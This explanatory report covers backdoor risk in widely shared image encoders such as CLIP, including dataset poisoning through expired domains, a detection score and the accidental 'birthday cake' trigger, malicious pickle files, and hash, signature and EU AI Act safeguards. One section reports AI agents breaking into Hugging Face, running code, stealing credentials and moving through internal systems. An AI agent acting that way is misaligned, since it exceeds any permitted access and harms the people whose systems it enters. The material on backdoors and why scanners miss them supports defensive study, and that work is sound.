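Most of these models attract little interest. Only 7% of the 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and larger than 300 MiB had two or more likes. OpenAI's CLIP release had far more monthly downloads than the other CLIP models in the table, which lists the figures Hugging Face displayed at the end of April 2026.

| Model | Monthly downloads |
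|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.8 million |
| fashion-clip | 2.44 million |
| Microsoft BiomedCLIP | 831,000 |
| LAION CLIP ViT-H/14 | 398,000 |
| LAION CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 70,500 |

The 28.8 million downloads come from far fewer people, because programs also fetch models automatically. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests keep downloading a small model that hardly anyone uses. Some people who download CLIP never use its image encoder. For example, early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, use only the text encoder from this release.

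Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs, so they could correct for some of this. They counted at most one download per user per day, and their rankings included only downloads within a year of a model's creation. On this measure, CLIP ViT-L/14 had 2.1% of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, the fourth-highest share of any model. No SigLIP or DINO release was in the top ten. Because of the one-year limit, the rankings reflect how quickly CLIP spread, not how many people use it now. Models that produce image embeddings fell from 14.8% of downloads in 2023 to 6.6% in 2025, but total downloads grew, so the number of downloads of these models may not have fallen.

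Download counts can also understate an encoder's reach. Developers may download CLIP once and publish a vision-language model that contains it, and everyone who downloads that model gets the encoder too. According to Liu and Zhang, LLaVA uses the version of CLIP ViT-L that takes 336-by-336-pixel images. An attacker who altered only that encoder would reach LLaVA but not MiniGPT, which uses EVA, or OpenVLA, which uses DINOv2 and SigLIP.

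Research tracing which models were built from which has mainly covered language models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found that 98,436 of the 109,211 models it examined (90.1%) descended from 161 base models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the family of one IBM language model has 147 members over five generations. These family trees depend on what developers declare. A developer who names only the language model as the parent of a vision-language model leaves no record of the encoder, so counts of an encoder's descendants are probably too low.

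### When a shared encoder is a single point of failure

Suppose every encoder has the same small probability $p$ of carrying a backdoor, independently of the others, and let $s_i$ be the share of downstream systems built on encoder $i$. The expected share of affected systems is then $p$, however concentrated the use of encoders is. Concentration changes the variance:

$$\text{variance of the affected share} = p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2$$

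The sum is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration and which Longpre and colleagues apply to models. Suppose $p$ is 1%. If everybody uses the same encoder, there is a 1% chance that every system has a backdoor. If ten encoders are equally popular, the chance that at least one has a backdoor is almost 10%, but usually only a tenth of the systems are then affected.

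Assuming that all encoders are equally likely to be attacked understates the risk in a concentrated market. An attacker who can choose will target the most popular encoder, so concentration also raises the expected damage.

How far the backdoor spreads depends on where the attacker tampers. If somebody replaced the weights in OpenAI's own repository, every later download would contain the backdoor. People who had already saved the clean file would keep it, but a program that fetches the latest version each time it starts could switch to the altered one without anybody noticing. If the provider had planted the backdoor before release, there would be no clean version to go back to.

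An altered copy of a model reaches only the people who download that copy. Hugging Face's page *clip vit large patch14* shows 8,950 monthly downloads for a version of OpenAI's model converted for web browsers, less than a three-thousandth of the original's count. A converted version of a smaller CLIP model was much more popular, ranking ninth in Longpre and colleagues' list of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 0.8% of downloads. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models had over 22% of the downloads in that list. Many users therefore download models from somebody other than the maker, though nothing suggests that any of these copies carries a backdoor.

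Poisoned web data can affect several encoders at once, because different organisations train on the same collections. Their backdoors may therefore not be independent, and if ten encoders have all learned the same trigger, using ten instead of one gives no protection. Encoders trained on the same poisoned data may not all learn the trigger, because providers alter their training pictures in different ways, and some of these alterations defeated the caption attack in Yang and colleagues' tests. But a user who compares two encoders as a precaution should check whether they share training data as well as whether they come from different companies.

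### Datasets whose pictures change after collection

The curators of a web dataset usually publish captions and links instead of the pictures. Everyone who trains on the data has to download the pictures, perhaps years later, and whoever controls a web address by then decides which picture goes with the caption. In a demonstration first published in 2023, Carlini and other researchers showed that an attacker could poison 0.01% of such a dataset by buying web domains that were about to expire. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites this demonstration and reports tests in which poisoning that share of the training data planted a patch backdoor in a ResNet-50 that succeeded every time.

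Huang and colleagues (not the BackdoorIDS team) encountered the same weakness without any attacker being involved. They could download only 2.3 million of the three million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions (CC3M) because many links had expired. Other links returned a notice that the image was no longer available, and the dataset still paired that notice with the missing image's caption. An attacker who bought the domain could replace the notice with any image.

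Curators could publish a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Anyone fetching the picture later could then detect a substitution. The check would also reject pictures that a website had only resized or compressed, and it would miss pictures that were already misleading when the curators collected them.

It has become harder for outsiders to check training data for poisoned pairs, because they can't search a dataset that a company hasn't released. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but only 39.8% in 2025.

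### The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

Where the data are public, an auditor can look for pictures whose embeddings are unusual. Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP model on the suspect data, then take random batches and measure how isolated each picture's embedding is. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. One of their scores is

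$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

For example, if $q$ is 0.6 from its $k$-th neighbour and each of its neighbours is 0.3 from its own, the score is 2. An ordinary picture scores about 1.

The method works because poisoned pictures are rare. Training moves pictures with the trigger to a region of their own, far from ordinary pictures. But if only one pair in 10,000 is poisoned, a batch of 2,048 seldom contains two of them, so a triggered picture usually has no near neighbours in its batch. When Huang and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in a ResNet-50 at this rate, a poisoned pair had a higher score than a clean one 99.86% of the time. They then used a refined version of the score to remove the most suspicious 10% of the data and trained a new model on the rest. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell only from 17.0%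 to 16.2%.

Vision transformers gave less reliable results. The score performed worst, at 71.48%, on a backdoor whose patch the attacker added only to pictures with accurate captions, though that backdoor succeeded only 19% of the time. The scan takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, but the auditor must first train a model on the suspect data, which takes far longer. The largest dataset tested had 12 million pairs, a small fraction of LAION-5B.

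Huang and colleagues also applied the method to the unmodified CC3M and inspected the highest-scoring pictures by hand. They found similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", which appear 798 times, in about 0.03% of the pairs. The researchers suspected that the picture had become an accidental trigger. To test this, they searched for a small pattern that, when pasted onto any picture, moves its embedding close to that of the cake caption. They did this for their own CLIP model and for one released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models. The patterns had success rates of 92.38% and 98.92% when pasted onto ImageNet photographs.

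They conclude that the dataset and a popular released model contain an unintentional backdoor. The evidence suggests this but doesn't establish it. Such a search can also find a pattern that fools a clean model, as an adversarial perturbation does, so a high success rate supports the conclusion only when compared with a baseline. The same search could be run for a caption that appears only once, or on a model trained without the cake pictures. If it then failed or needed a much larger pattern, the repetition would be the likely cause of the original result. A simpler test would be to paste one of the cake pictures onto other photographs.

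The cake caption also describes its picture accurately, whereas the caption attack trains the model to associate a patch with "basketball" on pictures that show no basketball. If a small piece of the cake picture outweighs everything else in a photograph, an attacker could exploit that, but the model may just be recognizing a cake. The cake appears 798 times in CC3M, but OpenCLIP trained its model on CC12M, so the count doesn't show how often the cake appeared in the released model's training data.

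The audit shows that the same picture and caption can enter a widely used dataset hundreds of times without anyone removing them. The number of copies exceeds the 300 poisoned pairs that Carlini and Terzis used in their main attack on a dataset of about the same size.

### Malicious code in model files

The documented attacks on model hubs mostly involve malicious code. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can use this to steal passwords or take control of the machine, without needing a trigger or changing the model's predictions.

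Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, report that the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of the more than one million models on Hugging Face, or about 0.04%. Verma and Patel write for Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, start from a list of 16,977 models that the scanning company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so it flagged roughly 1%. The dates and methods differ, but such a large gap between the two rates suggests that many flagged files are risky without being deliberate attacks.

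People kept using the flagged models despite public warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,757 of them (22.1%) appeared in the code of at least one open-source project. They also found 419 fine-tuned models derived from flagged models. One flagged text classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories. A backdoored encoder might also stay in use long after a public warning about it.

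Protect AI's "backdoor" category refers to backdoors in a model's architecture. An attacker can add an operation to the network that checks for a trigger and overrides the output, and a scanner can look for that operation in the file. BadEncoder and BadVision change only the weights of an otherwise normal network, so there is no added operation to find. Verma and Patel also describe EvilModel, which hides malware in the least significant digits of the weights and barely changes the model's behavior.

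| | Malicious code | Altered architecture | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker adds | Instructions that run when the file loads | An operation that reacts to a trigger | Nothing; he changes existing numbers |
| What happens | The attacker can take over the computer | The model gives a wrong output | The model gives a wrong output or embedding |
| Does it need a trigger? | No | Yes | Yes |
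| Can a scan for suspicious code or operations find it? | Often | Sometimes | No |

SafeTensors, a newer file format, stores weights without any executable code, which removes the risk of malicious code running when a model is loaded. It does not prevent backdoors in the weights themselves, since a SafeTensors file can store a backdoored CLIP encoder as well as a clean one.

Attackers can also get people to download the wrong model. Nguyen and colleagues cite work on typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a malicious repository under a name that resembles a popular one. If a developer deletes an account and the hub lets an attacker register the same name, programs that still use the old name could download the attacker's files. Either method could deliver malicious code or an encoder with altered weights.

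### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An intruder with access to the hub itself could replace an original upload. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by AI agents (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*, 2026). The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine in the company's data-processing system. From there they collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* dates the attack to the weekend of 11 July.

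The company said at the time that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. It made a stronger claim about its software, saying it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The finding about models was preliminary, because the investigation was still under way and verifying millions of model files would be a much larger job.

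When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which language model the agents ran on. The break-in shows that a hub's internal systems can be compromised, and an intruder with that access might try to change popular models.

### No confirmed case, and how little that proves

Help Net Security wrote in 2026 that security researchers had no record of BadBone in deployed systems. The wider evidence doesn't include a confirmed case of a similar attack either. Huang and colleagues describe their cake trigger as unintentional. Verma and Patel list a 2023 case in which attackers could distribute backdoored models through compromised container registries, but they don't name an image encoder, trigger or victim. The July 2026 disclosures describe stolen credentials but no altered models.

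This lack of reports is reassuring only to the extent that people would have noticed a backdoor. Suppose, for example, that you think there is a 10% chance that somebody has planted a backdoor in a widely used encoder. The lack of reports lowers that estimate to about 1% if 90% of such backdoors would have become public by now, but only to about 9.5% if 5% would have.

Backdoors in released encoders seem likely to go unnoticed. Hubs scan mainly for malicious code, and scanners designed for encoders miss some known attacks, especially those with faint triggers or those that fine-tuning activates. Users are also unlikely to find a backdoor by accident. If a classifier mislabels one photograph in a thousand, the error looks ordinary and its owner has no reason to suspect the encoder. Even an owner who did suspect it would need an image containing the trigger and a clean encoder for comparison.

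A better reason to think such attacks are rare is that criminals have easier options. Malicious code in a model file runs as soon as someone loads the file. A backdoor in an encoder is useful only if a suitable user builds on the encoder, the backdoor survives that user's training, and the attacker can then get a triggered image into the resulting system. An attacker who only wants to fool one public model can often compute an adversarial perturbation without tampering with anything. Attackers willing to accept this much delay and uncertainty are probably few and well funded, and they would also be the best at avoiding detection.

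### File hashes, signatures and provenance records

A user can detect a change to even a single weight of a downloaded encoder by comparing the file's hash with one from the original provider. A digital signature also ties the file to a key that only the provider should hold. Neither check can detect a backdoor that was already in the provider's file.

| How the backdoor gets in | Does the file match the provider's hash? | Is the provider's signature valid? |
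|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters a copy and republishes it | No | No |
| An intruder replaces the file in the provider's repository | No, if the user has the hash of the earlier file | No, unless the intruder also has the signing key |
| The provider plants it before release | Yes | Yes |
| The provider trains on poisoned web data | Yes | Yes |

The hash has to come from a source the attacker doesn't control. The Hugging Face page *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* offers a copy of the encoder used in LLaVA. The publisher says the file is unchanged and supplies a download tool that checks its hash. If the expected hash comes from the same publisher, a match shows only that the file arrived intact. To check that it is the file OpenAI released, the user needs a hash from OpenAI.

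Converted copies are harder to check because translating a model into another format or rounding its weights to save memory changes the hash, even if the person doing it is honest. A user could run the original and the copy on the same pictures and compare the embeddings, but that wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless one of the pictures had the trigger. It is safer for the user to download the original, check its hash and convert it herself.

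Few developers seem to verify the models they use. Verma and Patel say that developers rarely sign models and that checksums are rarely enforced, though they give no figures. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that use flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the model's origin. This shows that such checks are not common practice, but a method that looks for recurring patterns could miss a few developers who do check.

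A provenance record would list where a model's data came from, which model it was built on and who trained it. The closest equivalent on Hugging Face is the model card, a page that the developer writes. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had one, and that documentation tends to get shorter as developers adapt each other's models. Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards with more code examples and links to papers, but even a detailed card is weak evidence because an attacker could easily imitate all of these features.

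Verma and Patel propose a standard that would add hashes of the weights, a history of fine-tuning and results from tests for triggers. If someone finds a backdoor in an encoder, a signed history would help users trace which models descend from it. The test results would be less useful because they would cover only the triggers testers thought to look for.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Once the duties for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act (2024) apply, Article 15 will require these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers will have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components used in training. Many medical devices count as high-risk, so a company that trains a tumour classifier on a downloaded encoder could have to explain how it guards against a backdoor in that encoder.

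An encoder in a zero-shot classifier may not count as a component "used in training", because the builder trains nothing, although the general duty to resist manipulation would still cover the system. The article also doesn't specify which checks are enough. Recording the encoder's source and hash and running a scanner both take little effort, but neither would catch a backdoor like the one in *Poison-then-Hide* if the encoder's provider had planted it before release.

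These duties fall on the company that puts the finished system on the market, which usually had no part in training the encoder. Article 25 requires component suppliers to give that company the information and technical access it needs, under a written agreement. It exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that builds on a free encoder may therefore be responsible for the encoder's safety without any right to be told by the publisher how it was trained.
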